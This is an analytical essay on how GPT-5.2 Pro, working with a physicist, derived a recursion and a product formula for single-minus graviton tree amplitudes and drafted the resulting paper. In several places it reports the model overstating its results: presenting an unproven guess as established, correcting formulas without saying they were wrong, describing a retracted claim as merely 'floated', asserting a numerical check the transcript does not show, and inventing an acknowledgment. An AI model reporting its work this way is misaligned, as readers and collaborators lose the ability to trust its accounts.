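For two gravitons, the recursion gives [12]²/p² = [12]/⟨12⟩. A set of three can be split in three ways, each of which requires a two-graviton current. The recursion divides larger sets in the same way until only single gravitons are left. Every complete sequence of divisions is a branching diagram, with a denominator P² for each group that forms along the way.

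For momenta in general position, the result equals the sum over spanning trees with a factor [ij]/⟨ij⟩ on every link. For example, if z = (0, 1, 3) and the λ̃'s are chosen so that [12] = [13] = [23] = 1, then P² = −6. The three splits contribute −2, 0 and −4, so the recursion gives (−6)/(−6) = 1. The three spanning trees contribute 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which also add up to 1.

The model gave a general argument for this in its third reply. It extended the relation for a chain to any tree:

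P_S² = Σ_{(u,v)} ⟨uv⟩ [A,B],

where the sum runs over the links of the tree, and A and B are the two pieces left after removing the link (u,v). To see why, expand each [A,B] into pairs [ij]. A given pair appears once for every link on the path from i to j. Since ⟨uv⟩ = z_u − z_v, the angle brackets along the path add up to z_i − z_j, which is ⟨ij⟩. What remains is the sum of ⟨ij⟩[ij] over all pairs, and that is P_S².

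Multiplying the product for one tree by P_S² and using this relation gives one term for each link (u,v). In that term, the denominator ⟨uv⟩ cancels, leaving [uv][A,B] times the products for the two smaller trees. Among all the trees that split S into the same A and B, the connecting link can join any member of A to any member of B, so the factors [uv] add up to a second [A,B]. The total is [A,B]² F_A F_B, summed over all divisions, as the recursion requires.

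The advantage of spanning trees is that each factor involves only two gravitons, so no denominator contains the momentum of a larger group. They don't reduce the number of terms, since four gravitons have 16 spanning trees and 15 complete sequences of divisions, and the difference grows for larger sets. The formula is closely related to the known tree sum for amplitudes with two minus gravitons, so it was not a discovery. Miller proves it in an appendix. The relation for P_S² confirms the formula and also lets the master identity, which the gluon paper used only on chains, work on trees.

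### The first guess

The model had already proposed an answer in its second reply, before doing any of this. It considered the decay region, where one graviton comes in and the others go out, and suggested

M_{1…n} = Σ_T ∏_{(i,j)} |[ij]|,

with T running over all spanning trees on all n labels.

Several arguments supported the guess. In the gluon problem, each vanishing denominator leaves the sign of a bracket. Gravity has one more power of the bracket, which multiplies that sign to give the bracket's absolute value. A sum over all spanning trees also has full permutation symmetry, and the matrix-tree theorem turns it into a determinant. The sum also satisfies the user's soft theorem. When graviton 1 has low energy, the largest terms come from trees in which it is attached by a single link. That link contributes |[1i]|, and the rest of the tree is a spanning tree on the other labels.

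At this stage, the model called the tree sum a "right-looking" target and wrote that proving it would require the gravity versions of the gluon paper's vertex functions.

The model dropped this caution in its third reply. After solving for the current correctly, it turned to LSZ reduction, the step that puts the last graviton on shell. It replaced each link factor [ij]/(⟨ij⟩ + iε) with |[ij]| times a delta function, and asserted that the causality argument from the gluon paper would remove everything else. Then it attached the last graviton by "one extra edge". This gave its earlier guess, which it still had not proved but now called "the precise gravity analogue" of the gluon formula.

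The formula already fails for three gravitons. The model printed this case itself, in a list of "low-point checks":

|[12]||[13]| + |[12]||[23]| + |[13]||[23]|.

It didn't compare the expression with anything. The correct value is |[12]|, which follows from the ordinary three-graviton amplitude, [12]² times the four delta functions for momentum conservation. Rewriting those delta functions as the ones that define the half-collinear regime divides by |[12]|, leaving |[12]|. Momentum conservation also makes all three brackets equal in size, so the guess gives 3[12]², which has the wrong power and the wrong coefficient.

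The gap grows with more particles. For the four gravitons with z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2) from the first section, the guess gives 1,278 instead of 24.

The guess mistakenly includes an extra edge. A spanning tree on the n − 1 plus gravitons has n − 2 edges, so the amplitude should contain n − 2 brackets, and LSZ reduction doesn't add another. Checking the soft theorem couldn't reveal the mistake, because the theorem only relates the amplitude for n gravitons to the one for n − 1, so a formula that starts with one bracket too many has one too many at every n. The guess starts from |[12]| for two gravitons, but [12] is zero if their λ̃'s add up to zero.

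The model withdrew the formula in its seventh reply because the true answer in the decay region also contains step functions that remove some of the trees. This reason is correct, but it is separate from the surplus link, which the reply doesn't mention.

### The general region first

At the end of the third reply, the model offered to continue in the decay region by adapting the gluon paper's causality argument. The user redirected it with "Yes calculate outside of SD first. This is the first step." (\SD is the gluon paper's LaTeX command for the decay region.) The user didn't mention the error in this prompt, and it is unclear whether they had noticed it. This instruction follows the order of the gluon paper, which also starts with the general recursion.

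It was a short instruction, but it mattered. The model could no longer rely on an expected answer for the decay region, and had to construct the objects it had admitted were missing. They are two functions built from spanning trees:

V_S = Σ_T ∏_{(u,v)} |[uv]| Θ(−[A,B]/[uv])

V̄_S = Σ_T ∏_{(u,v)} |[uv]| Θ(+[A,B]/[uv]).

As before, A and B are the two pieces that remain after removing the link (u,v). V̄ sums over the trees in which [A,B] and [uv] have the same sign on every link, and V sums over those in which they have opposite signs on every link. Each tree contributes the product of |[uv]| over its links.

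The model called V "retarded" and V̄ "advanced", physicists' terms for opposite orderings in time. In the gluon paper, the corresponding functions run along a single chain and contain only signs. In the graviton case, each spanning tree plays the role of a chain, and absolute values replace the signs.

V enters because the tree formula for the current is no longer exact when the angle brackets vanish. Write T_S for the tree sum with the iε's included, and δ_S for the delta functions that make all the z's in S equal. Then

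T_S − δ_S V_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² T_A T_B.

The second term on the left is the only difference from the original recursion. It comes from applying the master identity to each tree separately. In the current, P_S² adds a denominator whose coefficient is always positive. The coefficients therefore can't all be negative, so the identity's term for that case is absent, leaving V but not V̄.

To absorb the correction, the model used blocks as in the gluon paper. Gravitons can form any blocks at all, not just consecutive ones, so the sum runs over set partitions. The number for a block S is now M̄_S, which is again 1 for a single graviton and 0 for a pair. For larger blocks,

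M̄_S = −Σ V_{S₁…S_A} M̄_{S₁} ⋯ M̄_{S_A},

summed over all ways to divide S into at least three smaller blocks. In V_{S₁…S_A}, each block acts as one particle whose λ̃ is the sum of its members' λ̃'s. The amplitude is then

M_{1…n} = −Σ (V − V̄)_{S₁…S_A} M̄_{S₁} ⋯ M̄_{S_A},

where the sum runs over all ways to divide the n − 1 plus gravitons into at least two blocks. Guevara and colleagues print these definitions and this recursion almost unchanged in the published paper.

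In this last formula, the fourth reply mistakenly summed over partitions of all n gravitons, including the minus one. This repeats the counting error from the first guess, so the reply lists a three-graviton amplitude whose terms have two brackets each. More seriously, if the set contains every graviton, momentum conservation gives λ̃_B = −λ̃_A for every cut, so [A,B] is zero and every step function is evaluated exactly at its jump, where it has no definite value.

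The sixth reply has the correct range, 1 to n − 1, and gives |[12]| for three gravitons. The model described the change as adopting the convention of the gluon paper's Appendix B, in which the minus particle comes last. It didn't say that the earlier formula had been wrong.

### The LSZ derivation

The combination V − V̄, which the model had carried over from the gluon paper by analogy, was the least supported part of the fourth reply. In the fifth prompt, the user asked the model to verify the formula "by performing the explicit LSZ", and it did so in about four printed pages.

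The calculation treats one spanning tree at a time. For every link (u,v), let b be z_u − z_v multiplied by the sign of [uv]. The link factor then becomes

|[uv]| / (b + iε).

Let a be −[A,B] multiplied by the sign of [uv]. The tree relation for the total momentum is then p_n² = −Σ ab, with one term per link.

LSZ reduction multiplies the current by p_n². Each term in Σ ab cancels one of the denominators, which leaves

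−∏ |[uv]| × Σ_e a_e / ∏_{e′≠e} (b_{e′} + iε),

where e and e′ label links. The sum is the one in the master identity, so it collapses to a product of delta functions. Since a is positive exactly when [A,B] and [uv] have opposite signs, the identity's all-positive term gives V and its all-negative term gives V̄, with the opposite sign. The extra denominator P_S² is gone at this point, which is why both terms now survive.

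One step is loose because the model dropped the delta function δ(Σ ab) that appears on the left-hand side of the master identity. It considered the factor redundant and remarked that the gluon paper had glossed over the same issue. The conclusion is still right, because momentum conservation supplies the missing factor. When graviton n is on shell, the four-dimensional delta function splits into the needed factor, δ(p_n²), along with one delta function that fixes z_n and two that balance the λ̃'s.

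The same model proposed the formula and derived it, so the derivation isn't an independent check. But it replaced an analogy with an argument that a physicist can follow line by line. It may also have corrected the counting, since LSZ reduction has to treat graviton n separately from the blocks.

### Four and five gravitons

For the sixth prompt, the user accepted an offer to insert V − V̄ into the recursion and write out the first cases. Three plus gravitons can form blocks in several ways, but any partition containing a pair drops out because M̄ is zero for pairs. Only the partition into single gravitons is left, so

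M_{1234} = V̄_{123} − V_{123}.

There are three trees to examine. With the same momenta as above, [12] = −1, [13] = −5 and [23] = −4, and the result is:

| Tree | Sign comparison on its links | Product of brackets | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3 | agree, agree | 1 × 4 | 4 |
| 1–3–2 | agree, agree | 5 × 4 | 20 |
| 2–1–3 | disagree, agree | 1 × 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 24. V is zero, since in none of the trees do the signs disagree on both links.

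This formula is symmetric in gravitons 1, 2 and 3, but the user had asked for symmetry in all four. The model dealt with the rest by saying that full symmetry is "just relabeling", which doesn't settle the matter, because graviton 4 plays a special part in the recursion. One can test it by leaving out graviton 3 instead and using trees on 1, 2 and 4. Two trees survive again, now with values 18 and 6, and the sum is still 24. Guevara and colleagues confirm that the symmetry holds in general but is not manifest in the recursion. For four gravitons they rearrange the step functions into a shorter formula that makes it visible:

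M_{1234} = ½ (|[12]||[34]| + |[13]||[24]| + |[14]||[23]|).

The five-graviton case is the first in which larger blocks matter. Of the 15 partitions of four plus gravitons, five contribute: the one into four single gravitons, and the four that combine one single graviton with a block of three. The model obtained

M_{12345} = V̄_{1234} − V_{1234} − |[15]|V_{234} − |[25]|V_{134} − |[35]|V_{124} − |[45]|V_{123}.

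(It wrote the bracket of graviton 1 with the block 234 instead of [15]. The two have the same size by momentum conservation.) Four points have 16 spanning trees, so the first two functions together contain 32 terms. The four smaller ones contain three each, which gives the 44 terms that the published paper reports. The formula is explicit but long, and the number of terms grows quickly as gravitons are added.

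### The missing factor of one half

The model then tested these expressions against the soft theorem from the second prompt and found that they did not agree with it. For four gravitons it calculated the limit by hand and got

M_{1234} → ½ (|[12]| + |[13]| + |[14]|) M_{234}.

The user's version lacks the factor of ½. If, starting from the momenta above, the energy of graviton 1 is reduced from 1 to a small number ε and graviton 4 absorbs the change, the amplitude becomes 24ε. The three brackets add up to 12ε and M_{234} is 4, so the user's theorem gives 48ε, twice the correct value.

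Momentum conservation makes the brackets [1i] add up to zero, so the positive and negative brackets have totals of equal size. With the factor of ½, the sum of the absolute values therefore equals the sum of the positive brackets. The gluon paper's soft theorem also has an explicit ½, which the user had probably lost when adapting the formula to gravity.

The model did better here than in its second reply, where it had treated the user's soft theorem as evidence for the first guess. With the correct factor, the guess would have failed that test. Here the model followed its calculation rather than the instruction and reported the mismatch, although it described the ½ as a matter of normalization. It also proposed doubling every M to remove the ½, but that would double both sides of the theorem and leave the ½ in place. Removing it requires multiplying the n-graviton amplitude by 2ⁿ, so that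 each additional graviton adds a factor of two.

The evidence for five gravitons is weaker. The model identified which terms contribute in the soft limit, but skipped the algebra that combines them and stated the result. It also reported checking this case numerically by choosing generic momenta, shrinking λ̃₁ and confirming that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The model may have run this check during its 35 minutes of thinking, but the transcript contains no momenta, ratios or code from it, so a reader can't verify that it did. The result is true at least in the part of the decay region covered by the later product formula, where the soft theorem follows directly from that formula.

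The user did not comment on the ½ at the time. Later, when asking for a full draft of the paper, they told the model to include it: "Also the soft factor has a factor of 1/2".

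## How GPT-5.2 Pro found the short formula

After six prompts, GPT-5.2 Pro had a recursion that covers all half-collinear momenta, but the five-graviton amplitude already had 44 terms. The next three exchanges led to a formula that fits on one line but holds for a smaller set of momenta. The model's thinking time for these three exchanges totaled about 77 minutes.

| Prompt | Request | Thinking time |
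|---|---|---|
| 7 | Do the "next natural step" | 30 min 27 s |
| 8 | "use the matrix tree thm to simplify your expression on Rn" | 26 min 38 s |
| 9 | Look for a narrower regime with a simpler answer, for instance one with a particular ordering of the z̃'s | 19 min 50 s |

### Why V vanishes in the decay region

GPT-5.2 Pro itself used the phrase "next natural step". At the end of its sixth reply, it had offered to keep following the gluon paper by restricting the momenta to a decay region, showing that V vanishes there, collapsing the recursion and evaluating what is left. So the plan came from the gluon paper, and its central argument came from the other OpenAI model, which had proved the gluon formula. GPT-5.2 Pro had to make that argument work for trees.

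In the decay region, which the model called R_n, graviton n is now the incoming one, and momentum conservation gives

z̃_n = (ω₁z̃₁ + … + ω_{n−1}z̃_{n−1}) / (ω₁ + … + ω_{n−1}).

The incoming graviton's z̃ is therefore the average of the outgoing ones, weighted by energy. Most of what follows depends on this fact.

The recursion's two tree sums, V and V̄, depend on the signs of [A,B] and [uv], where A and B are the pieces on the u and v sides of a link (u,v). These signs agree on every link of a tree that counts toward V̄, and disagree on every link of one that counts toward V. The bracket of two pieces has the same form as the bracket of two gravitons:

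[A,B] = Ω_A Ω_B (z̃_A − z̃_B),

where Ω_A is the total energy of piece A and z̃_A is its average z̃. Since the outgoing energies are all positive, the signs depend only on which piece has the higher average and which end of the link has the higher z̃.

The model then proved an identity that holds for every spanning tree:

Σ_{(u,v)} Ω_A Ω_B (z̃_A − z̃_B)(z̃_u − z̃_v) = Σ_{i<j} ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j)².

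The sum on the left runs over the links of the tree, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs of gravitons. As in the gluon proof, the right-hand side is positive unless all the z̃'s are equal, so the two signs must agree on at least one link. Every tree therefore contributes zero to V, so V is zero.

One example has four outgoing gravitons with ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1, 2 and 9, and a tree that links graviton 1 to each of the others. The three links contribute −8, −8 and 216 to the left-hand side, for a total of 200. The six squared differences also add up to 200. The signs disagree on two links and agree on the third, so this tree contributes to neither V nor V̄.

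The model proved the identity by expanding each average into pairs of gravitons and following the path between the members of each pair. It had used the same method in its third reply to show that P_S² = Σ ⟨uv⟩[A,B] for any tree. The new identity is a special case of that relation, though the model didn't mention this. The relation holds for any values of z, so setting every z_i equal to z̃_i gives the weighted-variance identity.

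In its third reply, GPT-5.2 Pro had also predicted that the squared bracket in the gravity recursion would make the sign conditions trivial, so the gravity case wouldn't need the gluon paper's weighted-variance argument. It ended up needing a more general form of that argument. Guevara and colleagues rely on the identity in the published graviton paper but don't write it down, just as they had left out the gluon version, so the transcript has the more complete proof.

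### A condition on every link

Once V is zero, the recursion collapses as it did for gluons. Only the partition into single gravitons survives, which leaves M = V̄.

Momentum conservation lets one replace [A,B] by [n,A], and the amplitude in the decay region becomes

M_{1…n} = Σ_T ∏_{(u,v)} |[uv]| Θ([n,A]/[uv]),

where T runs over the spanning trees on the n − 1 outgoing gravitons. Each step function is a yes-or-no condition on one link: the end with the higher z̃ must belong to the piece with the higher average z̃. If every link of a tree passes, the tree contributes the product of its brackets. If any link fails, it contributes nothing.

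The gluon formula has similar conditions, but gluons come in a fixed order, so there is only one chain and the conditions along it multiply. The gluon paper's short formula therefore covers the whole decay region. A graviton amplitude is a sum over many trees, and the cuts divide the gravitons differently in each tree. The model wrote in its seventh reply that the expression would not simplify further without additional restrictions on the momenta.

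At the end of that reply it withdrew its first guess, the sum over spanning trees without any conditions. It described the guess as something it had "floated earlier", although its third reply had presented the formula as a result. The correction also contains an error. The model wrote that the unrestricted sum would correspond to a special part of the decay region in which every condition is satisfied, but no such part exists when there are three or more outgoing gravitons. In that case, at least one outgoing graviton has a z̃ that is neither the highest nor the lowest. If its z̃ is below the average, a tree whose only link to it comes from the lowest graviton fails, because it is the higher end of that link but forms the lower piece. If its z̃ is above the average, a tree that instead links it only to the highest graviton also fails.

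### Why the matrix-tree theorem did not apply

The user next asked the model to simplify the tree sum with the matrix-tree theorem, which would make it a single determinant. The model had introduced the theorem itself, using it in its second reply to write the first guess as a determinant and in its third reply to do the same for the off-shell current. At the end of its sixth reply, it had predicted that V̄ would be a determinant of this kind.

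GPT-5.2 Pro now answered that the theorem could not be applied directly. The theorem needs one fixed weight for each pair of gravitons, because these weights are the entries of the matrix. In the decay region, the weight of a link is either |[uv]| or zero, depending on how the rest of the tree is arranged.

Four gravitons with z̃ = 0, 1, 2 and 9 show the problem. In the chain 1–2–3–4, cutting the link between gravitons 1 and 2 separates graviton 1, with z̃ = 0, from a piece whose average is 4. Graviton 2, the higher end of the link, is in the higher piece, so the link passes. In the tree that links graviton 1 to all the others, cutting the same link separates graviton 2, with z̃ = 1, from a piece whose average is 11/3. Graviton 2 is still the higher end but is now the lower piece, so the link fails. The same pair would need a weight of 1 in the first tree and 0 in the second.

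This answer was better than the model's answer at a similar point in its third reply, where it used an expected determinant in place of a derivation. Dropping the conditions here would also have produced a determinant that looked like a natural gravity formula.

Guevara and colleagues repeat the objection in a footnote to the published paper and add that it rules out a simple formula like the one Hodges found for amplitudes with two minus gravitons. The argument shows only that one can't read a matrix off the tree sum in the usual way, so a determinant could still exist for some other reason.

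The model offered two substitutes. The first uses the current before LSZ reduction, which is a sum over trees with fixed weights, so the theorem gives it as a determinant. LSZ reduction then extracts the amplitude from that determinant. This is correct but not much help in a calculation, because every entry of the matrix becomes singular at half-collinear momenta. The second substitute is an upper bound. The tree sum without conditions is a determinant, and the amplitude can't exceed it because every term is positive.

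More usefully, the model wrote in the same reply that a determinant could reappear in special parts of the decay region, where the signs in the conditions depend only on the link itself. It suggested that this could happen in very constrained "monotone" configurations, but gave no example. For the next step, however, it proposed redoing the LSZ calculation with the determinant, and it asked the user which version of the determinant to start from.

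### One graviton above the average

The user left that question unanswered and asked whether there was "any regime" in which V̄ would simplify further under additional conditions. They suggested a particular ordering of the z̃'s as an example and told the model to be "super explicit". The model found such a regime in just under 20 minutes.

It assumed that exactly one outgoing graviton has a z̃ above the average z̃_n, and numbered the gravitons so that

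z̃₁ < z̃₂ < … < z̃_{n−2} < z̃_n < z̃_{n−1}.

Graviton n − 1 is the outlier. The published paper calls this set of momenta R_{n,n−1}.

The assumption helps because, when any tree is cut at any link, the piece containing the outlier always has the higher average. The other piece contains only gravitons below z̃_n, so its average is below z̃_n. Since z̃_n is the average of all the outgoing gravitons, the piece with the outlier must have an average above z̃_n. The model's proof is the same in substance. It assigns each outgoing graviton the number ω_i(z̃_i − z̃_n). These numbers add up to zero, and only the outlier's is positive.

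The condition on a link is now only that the end with the higher z̃ lies on the outlier's side, and it no longer involves averages. A tree meets this condition on every link if z̃ rises with each step along the tree toward the outlier. Mathematicians call these increasing trees.

The user's suggestion most naturally means ordering the outgoing z̃'s, which would not have been enough. For example, the values 0, 1, 2, 9 and the values 0, 1, 4, 7 are in the same order, and with equal energies both sets average 3. But one graviton is above the average in the first set, and two are in the second. The essential part was the incoming graviton's position in the ordering, which the model supplied.

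### From increasing trees to a product

There are (n − 1)^(n−3) spanning trees on n − 1 points, but only (n − 2)! of them are increasing. For ten gravitons, this reduces 4,782,969 trees to 40,320. That is still many, but the model could now use a version of the matrix-tree theorem for directed graphs, in which each link points one way.

It drew an arrow from every outgoing graviton to each one with a higher z̃, and gave the arrow from i to j the weight |[ij]|. An increasing tree is then a set of arrows that leads every graviton to the outlier. The directed theorem gives the weighted sum over such trees as the determinant of a matrix Q, after one deletes the outlier's row and column. Its entries are

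Q_ii = Σ_{j>i} |[ij]|, Q_ij = −|[ij]| for i < j, and Q_ij = 0 for i > j.

Everything below the diagonal is zero because no arrow points to a lower z̃. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

M_{1…n} = ∏_{i=1}^{n−2} Σ_{j=i+1}^{n−1} |[ij]|.

The formula has one factor for each outgoing graviton except the outlier, and each factor is the sum of that graviton's brackets with all the outgoing gravitons above it. For ten gravitons, this gives eight factors and 36 brackets. Guevara and colleagues later obtained the same formula from a symmetry of self-dual gravity.

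The theorem is unnecessary here. In an increasing tree, every graviton except the outlier has exactly one link to a graviton above it. One can choose these links independently, because following them upward from any graviton always leads to the outlier, so every set of choices forms a tree. The sum over all combinations of choices is therefore a product of sums, which gives the formula directly, without a matrix. Neither the transcript nor the published paper uses this shortcut.

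For four gravitons, the formula reads

M_{1234} = (|[12]| + |[13]|) |[23]|.

If the outgoing gravitons have z̃ = 0, 1 and 5 and each has energy 1, the average z̃ is 2 and graviton 3 is the outlier. The formula gives (1 + 5) × 4 = 24, the same value the general recursion gave for these momenta.

### Five gravitons worked out

The gravitons with z̃ = 0, 1, 2 and 9 satisfy the outlier condition. Their energies are all 1, so momentum conservation gives the incoming graviton ω₅ = −4 and z̃₅ = 12/4 = 3. Only graviton 4 is above 3. Since the energies are equal to 1, each bracket is just a difference between two z̃'s:

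|[12]| = 1, |[13]| = 2, |[14]| = 9, |[23]| = 1, |[24]| = 8, |[34]| = 7.

The formula gives

M_{12345} = (1 + 2 + 9)(1 + 8)(7) = 12 × 9 × 7 = 756.

The same answer comes from adding up the trees. Four points have 16 spanning trees, of which six are increasing. Graviton 3 can link upward only to graviton 4, graviton 2 has two options, and graviton 1 has three:

| Graviton 1 links to | Graviton 2 links to | Graviton 3 links to | Contribution |
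|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 × 1 × 7 = 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 × 8 × 7 = 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 × 1 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 × 1 × 7 = 63 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 |

The contributions add up to 756. Two-thirds of the total comes from the tree in which every graviton links directly to the outlier.

The determinants show what the direction of the arrows changes. If one ignores the conditions and applies the ordinary theorem to the four outgoing gravitons, the matrix has the rows

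(12, −1, −2), (−1, 10, −1), (−2, −1, 10),

and its determinant is 1,134. This is the sum over all 16 trees, so the ten trees that fail the conditions would have added 378. The directed matrix has the rows

(12, −1, −2), (0, 9, −1), (0, 0, 7),

and its determinant is 756.

### Outside the one-outlier chamber

Reversing the sign of every z̃ turns the picture upside down, so a similar formula holds when exactly one outgoing graviton lies below the average. The model gave this version too. If the order is z̃₁ < z̃_n < z̃₂ < … < z̃_{n−1}, then

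M_{1…n} = ∏_{i=2}^{n−1} Σ_{j=1}^{i−1} |[ij]|.

For four gravitons, the two versions together cover the entire decay region except its boundaries, because one of the three outgoing gravitons is always on one side of their average and the other two are on the other. With four outgoing gravitons, two can be on each side, and then neither version applies. As the number of gravitons grows, the momenta have to be more lopsided, because a single graviton has to balance all the rest. The result is therefore narrower than the gluon formula, which has no such restriction within the decay region.

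The values z̃ = 0, 1, 4 and 7, again with equal energies of 1, lie outside the chamber. Eight of the 16 trees satisfy the conditions, and their contributions add up to 516, whereas the product formula would give (1 + 4 + 7)(3 + 6)(3) = 324. One of the eight is the chain 1–4–2–3, which contributes 7 × 6 × 3 = 126. It isn't increasing toward graviton 4, because z̃ falls from graviton 3 to graviton 2, but it satisfies the conditions because graviton 3 is now above the average too.

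The model called its result "the best possible" kind of simplification. Its explanation shows why the amplitude simplifies with one outlier, but doesn't rule out simplification in other regimes. The model immediately suggested trying exactly two outliers next, where the amplitude might become a sum over spanning forests. A spanning forest is a set of separate trees that together reach all the points, and here each tree would contain one outlier.

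That suggestion can't be literally right. Two trees on n − 1 points have only n − 3 links in total, but every term in the amplitude has n − 2 brackets, so at least one factor is missing. The model proposed the idea only as something to investigate, and wrote that it would need extra inequalities. The user then asked for a draft of the paper instead, and Guevara and colleagues leave any simplification of the general solution to future work.

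### How surprising was the technique?

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem using "a beautiful and surprising technique (the directed matrix-tree theorem)". This gives the theorem too much credit, since it isn't needed in this chamber and physicists had applied it to gravitons more than a decade earlier. *Twistor-strings and gravity tree amplitudes* (2012) uses a weighted matrix-tree theorem for directed graphs to sum tree diagrams in gravity. *Conformal and Einstein gravity from twistor actions* (2013) uses a directed version for forests to calculate amplitudes with two minus gravitons.

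One of the human authors knew the ordinary theorem well. *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an $Lw_{1+\infty}$ Ward Identity* (2025), by Guevara, Himwich and Miller, uses it to rewrite Hodges' determinant as a sum over forests, following earlier work by Feng and He. That paper appeared eight months before the recorded session. The user's request for the theorem could have come from this experience, the model's earlier suggestions, or both.

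The earlier papers don't solve the half-collinear problem, though. Their weights are fixed for each pair of points, so they don't cover conditions that change from tree to tree. GPT-5.2 Pro's more original contribution was to find a set of momenta for which those conditions become simple. After that, the directed theorem was a natural tool, and reaching the product took little more work. The mathematics is neat, but the proof is short, and a specialist who had already decided to look for such a regime could plausibly have found it.

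Credit for the decision to look for a narrower regime is harder to assign. The model had said in its seventh reply that any further simplification would require more restrictions, and in its eighth that a determinant might return in special configurations. The user's ninth prompt seems to draw on these remarks, so the idea probably wasn't the user's alone. But the user made it the task, whereas the model had treated it as a side issue and was ready to spend its next reply rewriting the LSZ step, which would have put the existing answer in a different form.

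After that, the model did the visible mathematics. The user had not mentioned an outlier, an increasing tree or a directed graph in any message up to this point, and the ninth prompt contains no formula. The user may have had a more specific answer in mind, but the wording, with its "for instance" and "etc", reads more like exploration than a hint. OpenAI's short account correctly says that the model produced the solution, but it leaves out that the model had first explained why the ordinary theorem would not work, and that it found the chamber only after the user asked it to keep looking.

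## From the model's draft to the published paper

Once GPT-5.2 Pro had the product formula for the one-outlier chamber, the user asked for a paper instead of more calculations. The last three timed replies in OpenAI's transcript contain two complete drafts and one extra passage, all in LaTeX, and took about 74 minutes of thinking. Guevara and colleagues released the finished paper on 4 March 2026, about two weeks after the session. They kept most of the model's derivation but put a different, symmetry-based argument before it.

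| Prompt | Request | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rewrite the whole gluon paper for gravitons | 36 min 33 s |
| 11 | Skip the general decay region and go straight to the one-outlier chamber | 17 min 32 s |
| 12 | Write an additional passage on MHV amplitudes | 20 min 14 s |

### The three drafting prompts

The user opened the tenth prompt with "We have acquired a vast knowledge" and asked the model to regenerate the gluon paper with gravitons in place of gluons. The user then sent more detailed instructions to use the one-outlier chamber for the paper's simple formula and to put the tree identity for P_S² and the gravity recursion in Appendix B. Permutation symmetry and the leading and subleading soft theorems were to replace the gluon paper's consistency conditions. The introduction needed only a few short paragraphs for the time being.

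In further messages, the user asked for a formal paper that copied the gluon paper's notation and algebra as closely as possible, and allowed the model to put any step it was unsure about in red.

The first draft works through the whole decay region before it gets to the chamber. In the eleventh prompt, the user asked whether the model could skip that stage and merge the arguments into a minimal derivation, with the five-graviton amplitude as a motivating example. The second draft does this. It states the five-graviton formula and the general one, then proves the general one inside the chamber.

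The user called the second draft "awesome" but had expected a section on MHV amplitudes, the ones with two minus particles, before the new material. That section was meant to introduce the spanning-tree notation on a familiar example. The model wrote out the known tree formula in two equivalent forms. It also gave Hodges' determinant in full, with its matrix and sign conventions, although the user had asked for only a brief mention.

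The human made most of the editorial decisions: which chamber to present, which conditions to list, what to cut and what to tell the reader first. The model supplied nearly all the text and equations. It also reused the gluon paper's author list, including "on behalf of OpenAI", and made up a short acknowledgment thanking unnamed colleagues.

### The red text

The only red passages in either draft concern the subleading soft theorem. When one graviton has low energy, the leading soft theorem gives the part of the stripped amplitude proportional to that energy. The subleading theorem gives the next correction, which is proportional to the energy squared. For a soft graviton s, the draft's formula for this correction begins

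½ Σ_{i≠s} |[si]| λ̃_s …

and the browser printout cuts the line off there, as it does with all long lines of the model's LaTeX. The surrounding text describes the correction as a first-order differential operator, so the missing part is almost certainly a derivative of the smaller amplitude with respect to λ̃_i.

If so, the formula works for four gravitons in the one-outlier chamber. Suppose the outgoing gravitons have z̃ = 0, 1 and 5, each has energy 1, and graviton 2 is the soft one. The amplitude without it is |[13]| = 5. The leading theorem multiplies this by ½(1 + 4 + 3) and gives 20. For the correction, adding λ̃₂ to λ̃₁ changes |[13]| by 4, and adding it to λ̃₃ changes it by 1. These changes have weights |[12]| = 1 and |[23]| = 4, so the correction is ½(1 × 4 + 4 × 1) = 4. The total is 24, which equals the full amplitude.

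In the first draft, a red sentence after the formula starts "We have checked" and breaks off just after what appears to be a mention of the recursion. No earlier reply in the transcript contains a check of the subleading theorem. In the second draft, the model made better use of the red text by replacing that sentence with one that begins "A complete derivation of", presumably to admit that a derivation was still missing.

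### An error in the prefactor

The model left its clearest mistake in black. Both drafts write the full amplitude as the stripped amplitude M multiplied by delta functions and a universal prefactor. The gluon paper has a prefactor of the same kind,

⟨r1⟩^(n+1) / (⟨r2⟩⟨r3⟩⋯⟨rn⟩),

where r is an arbitrary reference spinor and gluon 1 has minus helicity. For gravitons, with the minus helicity on graviton n, the model doubled the visible exponents:

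⟨rn⟩^(2(n+1)) / (⟨r1⟩²⟨r2⟩²⋯).

The printout cuts off the last exponent in the denominator, but the pattern is clear. Doubling looks reasonable because a graviton's polarization is two copies of a gluon's. One can test it by multiplying a particle's λ by a positive number t and dividing its λ̃ by t. The momentum stays the same, but the amplitude has to be multiplied by t⁻⁴ for a plus-helicity graviton and by t⁴ for a minus-helicity one.

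M and the delta functions for the λ̃'s don't change. The other delta functions, δ(⟨an⟩) for each plus graviton a, do change, because rescaling the argument of a delta function divides it by the same factor. The powers of t add up as follows:

| Contribution | Plus graviton | Minus graviton |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets with r | −2 | 2n + 2 |
| Delta functions | −1 | −(n − 1) |
| Total in the draft | −3 | n + 3 |
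| Required | −4 | 4 |

Both totals are wrong for every amplitude with three or more gravitons because the model doubled the brackets, while the delta functions still appear only once. The brackets have to make up the difference, so the exponents should be 3 in the denominator and n + 3 in the numerator. The exponents in the published paper give the scaling that gravitons require.

The error doesn't affect the product formula. In the frame the papers use for calculations, every bracket with r equals 1 or −1, and the prefactor drops out. But using the draft's general expression in another frame would have given a wrong amplitude. This kind of mistake is easy to miss in a draft that looks finished, and the red text didn't mark it.

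### What the authors kept and changed

The main parts of the paper compare like this:

| Part | Model's drafts | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* | Unchanged |
| Abstract | Opens like the gluon abstract and ends with symmetry under relabeling and the soft theorems | Keeps the opening, ends with Lw(1+∞) |
| Main argument | Recursion, then the chamber and its product formula | Chamber and product formula from symmetry, then the recursion |
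| Proof from the recursion | Complete | Nearly the same wording, with two steps shortened |
| MHV passage | Written for the main text | Shortened and moved to Appendix A |
| Master identity | Reprinted in an appendix | Reference to the gluon paper |
| Derivation of the recursion | Appendix B | Largely unchanged, with an explicit solution added |
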